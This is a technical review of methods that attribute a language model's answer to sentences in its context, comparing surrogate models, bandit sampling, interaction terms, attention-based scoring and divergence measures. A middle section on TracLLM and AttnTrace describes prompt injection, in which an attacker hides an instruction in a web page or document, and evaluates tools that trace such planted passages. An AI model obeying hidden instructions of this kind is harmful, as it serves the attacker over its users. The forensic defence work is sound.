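The main advantage of a surrogate model is that it can predict the effect of removing any group of sentences. To predict whether the model would still give the same answer without a whole paragraph, a user can add up the weights of that paragraph's sentences. The predictions are also easy to check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest fitting the surrogate to all but a few of the runs and seeing how well it predicts the others. If it predicts them badly, the user knows not to trust the scores. Deleting sentences only one at a time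 doesn't test what happens when several are missing.

Fitting a surrogate to random subsets also uses the runs efficiently. A leave-one-out run provides information about only one sentence, but each sentence appears in about half of the random subsets, so every run contributes to every weight. If one could run all the subsets and fit them without a penalty, each weight would equal the average logit with the sentence minus the average without it. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value. It counts every subset equally, while the Shapley value counts every subset size equally.

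The user also decides how many runs to make. Leave-one-out requires one run per sentence, and one of the Wikipedia articles in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests had 872 sentences. With ContextCite, a user can start with 32 runs and add more if the fit is poor. The user can then reuse the results to score any statement in the response with little extra computation.

Finally, ContextCite needs only the probability of the response from each run, while ARC-JSD needs full output distributions, which commercial services often don't provide. This advantage over divergence doesn't extend to single deletions, since the leave-one-out log-probability drop also needs only the response's probability.

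### Near the full context or far from it

One drawback is that the surrogate describes the model's behaviour when about half the context is missing, although the model wrote its response with all of it. In a context of 98 sentences, for example, a random subset nearly always contains between 35 and 63. LIME gives more weight to inputs near the original for this reason. ContextCite weights all subsets equally, so its formula has to fit them all.

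The earlier example of two sentences that only help together shows the difference. An unpenalised fit to all four subsets gives each sentence a weight of 3, the same as its Shapley value. But the formula predicts an increase of 4.5 for the full context, where the true increase is 6, and −1.5 for the empty one, where it is zero. The fit minimises the average error across the subsets, which leaves errors at both ends, so it doesn't have local accuracy.

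Monteiro Paes and colleagues' C-LIME stays near the full context by changing only a few pieces of text at a time. It limits the number of runs to a multiple of the number of pieces, for example ten runs per piece. Their L-SHAP removes only pieces close to the one it is scoring. This also keeps the number of runs proportional to the length of the context, but it can miss interactions between distant passages.

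MExGen makes long inputs more manageable by first scoring whole sentences and then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. It can also work with services that return only text. Of the measures it can use in that case, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, gave the results closest to those based on log-probabilities.

The C-LIME experiments compare it fairly directly with leave-one-out, because both methods used the same measure of change. The test was to delete each method's top-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the text, and measure how much the output changed. C-LIME beat leave-one-out in all five combinations of model and dataset. Some margins were small, such as 13.5 against 13.2 for news summaries by DistilBart, and others were larger, such as 31.7 against 28.3 for Flan-UL2. But C-LIME used more runs, so the extra computation may explain part of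 its advantage.

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged C-LIME's explanations more faithful than L-SHAP's, and explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures how convincing people found the explanations, not how accurate they were.

It isn't clear which weighting works best. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their equal weighting identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few runs. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, found the opposite with Llama-3.1-8B at 40 runs on three datasets. But they fitted SHAP to average log-probabilities and ContextCite to logits, so the weighting may not explain the difference.

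### Choosing each run from the results so far

ContextCite chooses all its subsets in advance. Pan and colleagues argue that this is wasteful after early runs have shown which sentences seem important. Their method, CAMAB (Findings of the ACL, 2026), treats the choice of subsets as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play while still learning how well each one pays.

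CAMAB uses the same linear formula but keeps a probability distribution over its weights. It begins with a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random value for each weight from the current distribution.
2. Keep the sentences whose drawn weights are positive and delete the others.
3. Run the model and record the average log-probability of the response's tokens.
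4. Update the distribution with the result.

One way to choose which sentences to include in each run is Linear Thompson Sampling, from *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012), which extends a rule that William Thompson proposed in 1933. In the first run, each sentence has an even chance of being included, as in ContextCite. In later runs, sentences that seem useful are nearly always included, while uncertain ones are included in some runs and left out of others. Each sentence's final score is the average of its weight's distribution.

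Pan and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring the drop in average log-probability:

| Method | Sentences deleted | 20 runs | 40 runs | 60 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 1 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.265 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| CAMAB | 3 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| SHAP | 3 | 0.362 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.704 |
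| CAMAB | 5 | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| SHAP | 5 | 0.414 | 0.648 | 0.710 | 0.747 |

With 20 runs, CAMAB was far ahead, but by 100 runs SHAP had overtaken it for groups of three and five sentences. This follows from CAMAB's design, because Thompson Sampling searches for subsets that make the response likely, which isn't quite the same as measuring every weight accurately. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that CAMAB can settle on a poor solution and that broader sampling may be better when runs take little compute. Each run also depends on the one before, so CAMAB can't make all its runs in parallel as ContextCite can.

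At 40 runs, CAMAB also agreed better with human judgement. Its top-ranked sentence was a gold sentence for 78% of 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 68% for SHAP.

### Exact Shapley values for a simpler model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated runs by replacing the language model with a much simpler nearest-neighbour vote. For every token in the context, the method stores a numerical representation of the words that precede it in its sentence. To explain a response token, it represents the query and the response so far in the same way, then finds the most similar stored entries, which vote on the next token. A known algorithm computes exact Shapley values for this kind of vote in time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. Each sentence's score is the sum of its token scores.

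The values are exact for the vote, but they don't measure how the language model would respond to a deletion. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. In the mosquito example, the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings" would get no credit for the word "two", although deleting that sentence changed the model's prediction more than deleting any other.

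TokenShapley was good at finding matching text but less good at finding the sentences that influenced the model. On Natural Questions, where the correct source is the passage that contains the answer, 34.4% of TokenShapley's top five sentences were correct, compared with 33.9% for ContextCite with 256 runs. But when Xiao and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences from news articles that Llama-3.1-8B had summarised, the log-probability fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs and 0.88 for ContextCite with eight.

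### Adding interactions to the formula

Other researchers kept the repeated runs but gave up the assumption that effects simply add up. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". A linear formula has to score "never" and "fails" separately, but the praise comes from the two words together. SPEX therefore includes terms for groups of inputs:

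$$\hat{g}(v) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|T \cap v|}$$

Each term belongs to a group T and has size F(T). Its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are present.

A context of 98 sentences has more than 70 million groups of up to five sentences, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and uses an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, to choose which sentences to delete. It then identifies the important groups from how the model's output changes. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

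Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. They noticed that when a group of inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding this structure because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on random subsets of the inputs, then extracts the important groups from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs.

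Butler and colleagues also fitted a LASSO to the same runs. As the number of runs grew, its accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving. Extra runs make a linear formula's weights more precise, but the formula still leaves out interactions. Even at the lowest setting in these tests, ProxySPEX would need about 1,300 runs for 100 sentences, so the linear formula remains the practical choice when only a few dozen runs are possible.

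## The case for estimating removal effects without running every removal

The log-probability drop from deleting one sentence is easy to interpret. A drop of 3 bits means the response is eight times less likely without the sentence. Liu and colleagues see only one problem, the amount of computation required. Their HotpotQA contexts average 41 sentences, so scoring one response takes 41 extra runs. For long contexts, this can take far more computation than generating the response.

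Several groups have tried to estimate the effects of deletions without running them all. Even a perfect estimate would have the same limitations as removal itself. For example, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage supporting the answer may score near zero because the model had already learned that information in training.

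### Making the deletions cheaper

AttriBoT avoids repeating work the model has already done. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, that later tokens use to draw information from it. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it. If the tenth of 40 sentences is removed, the keys and values for the first nine are the same as in the full run, so the model can reuse them and process only the 30 sentences that follow. In theory, this halves the average computation per deletion, though Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with the same scores apart from small rounding differences. ContextCite would gain little from this because, on average, its random subsets match the full context for only about one sentence before the first gap.

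AttriBoT can also test whole paragraphs before it tests sentences. It deletes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few whose removal lowers the response's probability most. It then joins these into a shorter context and deletes its sentences one at a time. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out makes 50 runs on 49 sentences each, so the model processes 2,450 sentences. Testing paragraphs first takes ten runs on 45 sentences each and, if AttriBoT keeps two paragraphs, ten more runs on nine sentences each, for a total of 540 sentences.

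This works only if an important sentence makes its paragraph score high too. On HotpotQA, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the drop from deleting a paragraph and the sum of the drops from deleting its sentences. However, the final scores come from the shortened context, so they can differ from the effects of the same deletions in the full context.

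Each run takes less computation with a smaller model. Liu and colleagues gave the 70B model's responses to smaller Llama models and measured the log-probability drops in those models. The smaller model doesn't have to be able to write the response itself. The scores correlated with the 70B model's at 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.88 for a 1B model. Computation per run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 1B model needs about one seventieth as much as the 70B model.

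The results were somewhat worse when the small model came from a different family, for example when Mistral 7B replaced the small Llama models. Models trained on different data store different facts, which affects how much they depend on the context. The same problem could arise within a family, since a 70B model probably stores facts that a 1B model doesn't. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, suggest using an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B when the model that produced the response is closed. The scores then describe the substitute's behaviour and are hard to check against the original.

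A safer option is to use the small model only to draw up a shortlist, which the large model then scores. To check how well this works, Liu and colleagues used an outlier test to find the sentences that scored exceptionally high under the 70B model. The 8B model ranked 85% of them among its top ten. A ten-sentence shortlist would leave out the other 15%, so the large model would never score them.

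These techniques work well together because they save different things. Together they made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response. The 70B model took 18 seconds of GPU time on average to generate a HotpotQA response, so a 30-fold speedup would bring attribution down to about 0.6 seconds.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is high when the correct sentences rank near the top. The 300-fold speedup reduced this score by about 10% when the human annotators' gold sentences were counted as correct. The shortcuts reduced agreement with the 70B model's own exact scores more than agreement with the annotators. Agreement with the model's scores matters more for their purpose, because they set out to reproduce the model's removal effects, and the model may not have relied on the gold sentences.

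All of these tests used question answering, where a few sentences usually determine the answer. For such tasks, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping three to five sentences or paragraphs. That number could be too small for summaries, because in the ContextCite experiments a single statement in a news summary often depended on more sentences than that.

### Which shortcuts would work for divergence

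ARC-JSD makes the same deletions as leave-one-out, so it could use some of the same shortcuts. Caching works unchanged because the stored keys and values lead to the same output distributions, and one can compute either a log-probability or a JSD from them.

Testing paragraphs first should also work, although the sentence scores would no longer add up to the paragraph's score. JSD can't exceed one bit per token, so if deleting either of two sentences causes a divergence of 0.8 bits at some token, deleting both can't cause 1.6. The paragraph would still score high enough to be kept. Either measure could miss sentences that push the prediction in opposite directions, since deleting them together may leave the output almost unchanged.

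It is less clear whether a small model could replace a large one. The small model could easily compute JSD from its own distributions with and without each sentence, but the correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 concern only the probability of the response. Two models might show the same drop in the probability of "two" after a deletion but spread the lost probability differently over "four", "six" and the rest of the vocabulary. JSD also depends on that spread, so someone would have to measure directly how closely the two models' JSD scores match. Using the small model only to make a shortlist carries less risk, because it could choose candidate sentences by log-probability and the large model could then compute their JSD scores.

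### Searching a long context by halves

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, wanted to investigate attacks on language models. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document that the model will later read. Once the model has given the attacker's answer, an investigator needs to find the passage responsible, perhaps among hundreds. The user of TracLLM chooses how many passages to look for, K, and the search then works as follows:

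1. Divide the context into about 2K groups of passages.
2. Score each group and keep the K groups with the highest scores.
3. Split each of these groups in half and score the halves.
4. Repeat until each remaining group is a single passage.

With 160 passages and K set to five, the search scores ten groups of 16 passages, then ten groups of eight, and so on down to ten single passages. This takes 50 scores instead of 160, and doubling the context length would add only one more round of ten.

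TracLLM runs its search three times, scoring groups differently each time. The first search deletes each group, the second gives the model that group alone, and the third estimates the group's Shapley value from 20 random orders. Each search produces its own K passages with their scores, and every other passage counts as zero in that search. TracLLM doubles the deletion score, then takes the highest of the three as the passage's final score. For the Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of the effects measured for a group. Wang and colleagues explain this with two statements, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Adding the second makes the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie much more likely, but only if the first is already there. Averaging over all orders would dilute this effect. However, the result is no longer a true Shapley value, and it doesn't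 estimate the effect of deleting the passage. TracLLM is therefore better suited to ranking passages than to measuring their effects.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of these that contained part of the instruction:

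| Method | Precision | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite with 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |

Leave-one-out did badly because deleting one copy of the instruction left four others in place. Giving the model each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, but the test favours this method because any one copy was enough to produce the answer. In another experiment, one passage contained Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output it. The single-passage method found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

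Wang and colleagues also proved that TracLLM finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, provided that it uses exact Shapley values and K is large enough. The model gives the response only if all the responsible passages are present in the first case, and whenever at least one is present in the second. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two, which can occur in real contexts, for instance when an answer needs one fact that appears once and another that appears twice. A search that takes several minutes is too slow for checking answers as a user reads them. The researchers recommend TracLLM for investigating attacks and finding faults, where speed matters less.

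### Learning removal effects from attention

A model computes attention weights whenever it writes a response. These weights show how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token, so they might reveal which sentences matter without any deletions. But simply adding them up isn't reliable. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the totals matched exact leave-one-out about ten points better for a 72B Qwen model than for the 70B Llama model.

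Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, noticed that some heads are much more informative than others. In one example, a model read a report of an American football game and answered that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to these three numbers in the report, while two other heads focused on unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

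$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h A_h(s)$$

A_h(s) is the total attention from head h to the tokens of sentence s, averaged over the response tokens. The coefficient θ_h is the same for every context and response.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples, with the model run on 32 random ablations of each, for a total of 64,000 runs. For each ablation, AT2 predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the pieces that remain. Training adjusts the coefficients until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the logit of the response's probability. After that, scoring a new response requires no deletions and takes less than half as long as one forward pass. Beyond about 2,000 responses, AT2 takes less computation in total, including training, than fitting a new surrogate to 32 runs for each response.

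AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted to many runs for each response. It did almost as well when trained on general instructions instead of examples from the task. Using AT2 to choose which HotpotQA passages to keep before the model answered again improved the answers more than using a 32-run surrogate.

The training ablations delete about half of the context, so AT2 learns to predict the effects that ContextCite measures, not the effects of single deletions from the full context. One could train the same formula on single deletions or on divergences, but it isn't clear how well attention weights would predict either.

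AttnTrace is less favorable to learned coefficients. AT2 did less well in the paper's tests on attacks, and the paper suggests that the most useful heads may vary with the task. It also reports that attention spreads out when several passages could each produce the response. Its method therefore counts only the most strongly attended tokens in each passage and averages the results over random subsets of the context, in which competing passages are less likely to appear together. On HotpotQA, the method found malicious instructions with a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100.

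Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on ordinary questions and summaries, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones. AT2 learns to predict the size of a deletion's effect, and AttnTrace's success at finding planted passages doesn't establish that its scores predict this too.

### A guarantee on the error

The methods so far can estimate the effect of a deletion badly, with no sign that the estimate is wrong. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, which Christopher Liaw and three colleagues released in November 2026, gives an algorithm with a proven limit on the error if the model meets a condition called stability.

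The algorithm treats deletion as a gradual process. Each sentence gets a dial that runs from 0, where the sentence is fully present, to 1, where it is gone. Turning the dial reduces the attention that other tokens can give to the sentence. At 1 the result is the same as deletion, except that the remaining tokens keep their original positions. The log-probability of the response, φ, is then a smooth function of the dials, so a Taylor series can describe it:

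$$\phi(\text{sentence } i \text{ deleted}) = \phi(\text{full context}) + a_i + A_{ii} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here aᵢ is the slope of φ as dial i begins to turn, and Aᵢᵢ describes how that slope changes. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the slopes for all sentences. But the slope measures only the effect of fading a sentence slightly, and deleting it may have a very different effect.

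Computing Aᵢᵢ separately for each sentence would take as many runs as deleting each one. The algorithm instead turns all the dials together by random amounts g₁ to g_d and computes how the slopes change. The change in slope i mixes the sentence's own term with its interactions with every other sentence, Aᵢⱼ. Multiplying by gᵢ and averaging over many random draws removes the interactions, because the random amounts are independent and have an average of zero. If they also have a variance of one, then

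$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g_i \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, g_j\Big] = A_{ii}$$

Each draw, called a sketch, provides information about every sentence. The algorithm uses random complex numbers so that the same approach works for higher-order terms. It discards extreme values before averaging, then makes exact deletions for the sentences whose estimates seem least certain.

If the interactions were strong, they would take a great many draws to cancel. The stability condition limits them. It requires the combined size of all the terms at each order of the Taylor series to shrink quickly as the order rises:

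$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0$$

T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the terms of order r, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares. If B is 4, for example, the limit falls by a factor of four with each order. The number of calls stays the same in longer contexts only if α also doesn't grow with the number of sentences. Together, these conditions mean that complicated interactions must contribute little in total, however long the context is. A response that depends on many sentences in combination might not meet them.

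For a stable model, the algorithm estimates every single-deletion effect to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using a number of calls on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of sentences doesn't appear in this formula. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Sam Gunn developed an earlier method for training data. A more direct adaptation of it would need about four times as many calls to halve the error, and the number of calls would also grow slowly with the length of the context.

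Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm that accesses the model only through its outputs and their derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which the problem is equivalent to estimating the diagonal of a matrix from its products with vectors. The limit doesn't apply to methods that use the model's internal structure or offer no guarantee, so it is consistent with AttriBoT's large speedups. When the context is short, deleting every sentence separately remains an option.

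The formula also leaves out the constants, which are large. With ε at 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 calls. If a context has fewer pieces than that, the algorithm deletes each one in turn. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it must compute the slopes and their higher derivatives. With these settings, the theorem offers no saving for a context of 100 sentences, though it could help with scoring individual tokens in a very long context. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so far fewer calls may be enough in practice.

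The experiment is too small to settle this. It used Llama-3.2-1B and a single prompt with 12 short passages, one of which says a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. The researchers used the slopes to identify this passage, measured its effect exactly, and kept it in the prompt while they estimated the effects of the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight sketches each, and the estimates varied less than those from the earlier method. The Taylor terms also shrank over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability. But this result covers only the 11 irrelevant passages, so it doesn't show whether the condition holds for a passage that the answer depends on. The researchers call their experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that deleting the 12 passages directly may be faster.

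The theorem applies to any single number computed from the model's output, so one could use the JSD from the full-context distribution if it met the stability condition. But JSD would be harder to estimate than the log-probability. It is zero for the full context and never negative, so its slope there is zero for every sentence. The slopes, which the algorithm obtains exactly, would therefore provide no information, and the scores would depend entirely on the noisier estimates of the higher-order terms.

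## Whole distribution or probability of the response: what should be measured

ARC-JSD and the leave-one-out log-probability drop use the same deletions and differ only in the number computed from each run. When averaged over many responses, the drop is also a divergence. But for a single response, the two measures can give different sentences the highest score.

### The average drop is a KL divergence

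Suppose a model writes a response by sampling each token from its output distribution. Let p(R) be the probability of response R with the full context and p∖s(R) its probability without sentence s. The log-probability drop is the logarithm of their ratio. It varies from one response to another, and its average over everything the model might have written is

$$\sum_R p(R)\,\log\frac{p(R)}{p^{\setminus s}(R)} = KL(p \,\|\, p^{\setminus s})$$

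This is the definition of KL divergence, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

In the mosquito example, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "four" 0.1, and without the sentence about wings it gives each 0.5. If the model writes "two", the drop is 0.85 bits. If it writes "four", the drop is −2.32 bits, because "four" was more likely without the sentence. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

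The same thing happens at each token of a longer response. The drop for the whole response is the sum of the drops at its tokens. Hold the first j − 1 tokens fixed and average the drop at token j over every token that could come next:

$$\sum_t P_j(t)\,\log\frac{P_j(t)}{P_j^{\setminus s}(t)} = KL(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{\setminus s})$$

Averaging over the possible beginnings and adding up the positions gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

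$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{log-probability drop}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j KL(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{\setminus s})\Big] = KL(p \,\|\, p^{\setminus s})$$

So when a response is sampled, the log-probability drop and the sum of token-level KL divergences both estimate the same average. Neither does if the model always picks its most probable token, because the response is then not a random draw.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared the two estimates in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They wanted to measure how far training moves a model from its starting point, but the same mathematics applies to one model with two different contexts. They expected the token-level sum to vary less, because at each position it averages over all the tokens the model could have written, while the log-ratio depends on the one it drew. They tested this on GPT-2 before and after training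 it to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. Both estimates averaged 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-ratio and 0.11 for the token-level sum, so the token-level sum had about half the variance. Unlike the log-ratio, it also can't be negative.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that the token-level sum can have the higher variance, although the variance fell in every configuration they tested. Their result contradicts Amini and colleagues' proof that the sum's variance is never higher.

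The token-level sum can vary more between responses than the log-probability drop. Suppose that with the full context, a model answers "two" or "a pair" with equal probability. Without one sentence, it starts with "two" 20% of the time and "a" 80% of the time, and after "a" it gives "pair" a probability of only 0.25. The log-probability drop is 1.32 bits for either answer, so it has no variance. The token-level sum is 0.32 bits for "two" and 2.32 bits for "a pair", so its average is also 1.32 bits, but it is wrong for each response. For "a pair", the negative drop at "a" partly offsets the large drop at "pair", and averaging each position separately loses this. Re and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates. With the best choice of weight, the combined estimate never has more variance than the log-probability drop.

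How much this matters for attribution depends on the question. If someone wants to know how a sentence affects the model's answers in general, the drop's variation from response to response is noise, and the token-level KL is usually less noisy. But a user who asks why the model wrote "four" is asking about one particular response. The drop of −2.32 bits is the exact change in that response's log-probability, while the KL divergence is 0.53 bits whether the model wrote "two" or "four".

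### JSD doesn't add up across tokens

JSD has no such simple chain rule. If a fair coin decides whether the model answers with the full context or the shortened one, JSD is the information the output gives about the result of the coin flip, so it can't exceed one bit. If the first token already reveals which context the model had, the rest of the response adds no information. ARC-JSD scores every token as if the result were still unknown and adds up the scores. Two tokens that each fully reveal the context therefore contribute two bits, although the JSD between the distributions over whole responses is only one bit.

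The ARC-JSD score is therefore a sum of local changes, not an estimate of the distance between responses, and this can affect how sentences rank. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each position. Deleting a sentence that contains a founder's name lowers the probability of one token from 0.99 to 0.001, and deleting a sentence about the general topic lowers the probability of each of twenty tokens from 0.9 to 0.65. The topic sentence has the higher ARC-JSD score (1.35 bits against 0.95), but deleting the sentence with the name causes a slightly larger drop in log-probability (9.95 bits against 9.39). The rankings differ because each token adds at most one bit to the ARC-JSD score, even if the model could hardly have written it without the deleted sentence.

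### Supporting and distracting sentences

A divergence shows how far a distribution moved but not whether it moved toward the response or away from it. Suppose a context contains a sentence saying that mosquitoes have a pair of wings and another saying that most flying insects have four. The model answers "two" with a probability of 0.6. Deleting the sentence about mosquitoes lowers this to 0.2, and deleting the one about other insects raises it to 0.95. With only two possible tokens, the measures are:

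| Measure, in bits | Supporting sentence deleted | Distracting sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop | 1.58 | −0.66 |
| JSD | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| KL from the full-context distribution to the ablated one | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| KL in the opposite direction | 0.483 | 0.480 |

With natural logarithms, the log-probability drops are 1.10 and −0.46. JSD ranks the distracting sentence first, so a user who looked only at the top result would find the sentence that made the answer less likely. That sentence did influence the model, and a user who wants to know what made the model less certain should see it. But it isn't the source of "two", and the JSD score doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the answer's probability.

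Li and colleagues report that deleting the sentence with the highest JSD lowers the answer's likelihood the most. If so, distracting sentences rarely had the highest JSD in their data. Retrieved passages that contradict one another would be a harder test.

The sign can also help explain bad answers. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token with a log-ratio similar to the log-probability drop. They average over all the tokens that could replace it, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt, instead of deleting it. A negative score means the response would have been more likely, on average, with a different token there.

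In one of their tests, a prompt labelled "Passage" described the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right year, 1997, but surrounded it with stray punctuation and an irrelevant remark about grammar. The model splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model favoured "entence", the ending of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model began with "The answer is 1997." This is only one example from a study of seven prompts, but it shows a use for negative scores, because a divergence could have shown that "age" mattered but not that it worked against the response.

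ARC-JSD could recover the sign without extra model runs, because its existing runs already compute the probability of each response token. One could give the JSD at each token the same sign as that token's log-probability drop. In the example with the wings, the scores would become 0.125 and −0.141, and the supporting sentence would rank first.

### Choosing among divergences

Li and colleagues considered four alternatives to JSD. Their main objection to KL divergence is that it has no upper limit, so a single token can dominate a sentence's score if it becomes very unlikely. They object to the log-probability drop for the same reason. They also point out that the ranking of sentences can depend on which direction of KL is used, and that there is no principled reason to prefer either. In the table above, KL puts the distracting sentence well ahead in one direction and the supporting sentence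 barely ahead in the other. Adding the two directions together avoids having to choose between them, but the sum still has no upper limit.

The chain rule seems to weaken the objection about direction. The model generated the response with the full context, and only the divergence from the full-context distribution to the ablated one equals the average drop in log-probability, which is a reason to prefer that direction.

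Unlikely tokens also distort KL less in this direction than Li and colleagues suggest, because KL weights each token by its full-context probability. A token that falls from 1% to one in a million adds only about 0.13 bits. KL becomes very large only when a reasonably likely token becomes almost impossible, which may be what a user wants to find. Li and colleagues' argument is stronger for comparisons between layers inside the model, where a few extreme values would make it hard to tell which layer changed more.

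**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest total amount of probability, weighted by the distance it moves between tokens, needed to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a distance between every pair of tokens, and Li and colleagues argue that no choice of distance is satisfactory. Spelling puts "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon". Distances between the model's stored token representations reflect meaning better, but ignore how a token's meaning changes with context. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 23 billion ordered pairs. One can limit the calculation to the few hundred most likely tokens, but that adds another setting that may affect the ranking.

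**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** has a similar problem. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two tokens. If the kernel treats any two different tokens as equally dissimilar, MMD becomes the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. This distance gives a change of one percentage point the same weight whether the token was likely or not.

**Total variation** requires no such choices. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the total probability that moved. Li and colleagues object that it does not account for where the probability went.

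Li and colleagues tested the alternatives on three question-answering datasets, TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. According to their charts, JSD offered the best trade-off between computation and accuracy, with accuracy measured by how often the top-ranked sentence was a gold sentence. Wasserstein distance and MMD take much more computation than JSD. KL and total variation take about the same amount, so any advantage JSD has over those two must come from accuracy. They don't discuss a separate result for the log-probability drop, so it's unclear from the experiment whether JSD would beat it on the same deletions.

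### An example that counts against JSD

Li and colleagues show a weakness of total variation with an example in which two deletions both give a value of 0.05, but only one changes the most likely token. With the full context, three tokens have probabilities 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. One deletion moves five percentage points from the third token to the second, giving 0.52, 0.48 and 0, so the first token is still the most likely. The other moves five points from the first token to the second, giving 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05, so a model that always picks the most likely token would now write the second token instead of the first.

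Li and colleagues stop there, without working out JSD for the same numbers:

| Measure | Top token unchanged | Top token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| JSD | 0.0260 bits | 0.0019 bits |
| KL from the full-context distribution | infinite | 0.0076 bits |
| Log-probability drop of the original top token | 0 | 0.15 bits |

JSD scores the harmless deletion about 14 times higher than the one that alters the output, which is worse than a tie by the standard Li and colleagues apply here. KL divergence does even worse, and only the log-probability drop ranks the two deletions correctly.

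JSD behaves this way because it depends on relative changes. When a change is small, each token contributes roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{(\text{change in probability})^2}{\text{average probability in the two runs}}$$

The least likely token's probability fell from 0.05 to 0, so its average over the two runs is 0.025. The most likely token's probability also fell by 0.05, from 0.52 to 0.47, so its average is 0.495. The same loss therefore counts roughly twenty times as much for the unlikely token.

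The example doesn't show how often this happens with real models, where deleting an important sentence often changes the probability of the response token by much more than five points. It is also a near-tie, so a very small shift is enough to change the output. If the aim is to find deletions that change the model's choice, checking the top token directly is simpler, as in the research on pivot words. The example also isn't an argument for JSD over total variation.

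### A published score above the limit

The top sentence for the response "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." scored 41.86, which is impossible under the published formula however the text is divided into tokens. The formula allows at most one bit per token, and the response has 22 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so the score couldn't exceed 22 bits even if every character were a separate token.

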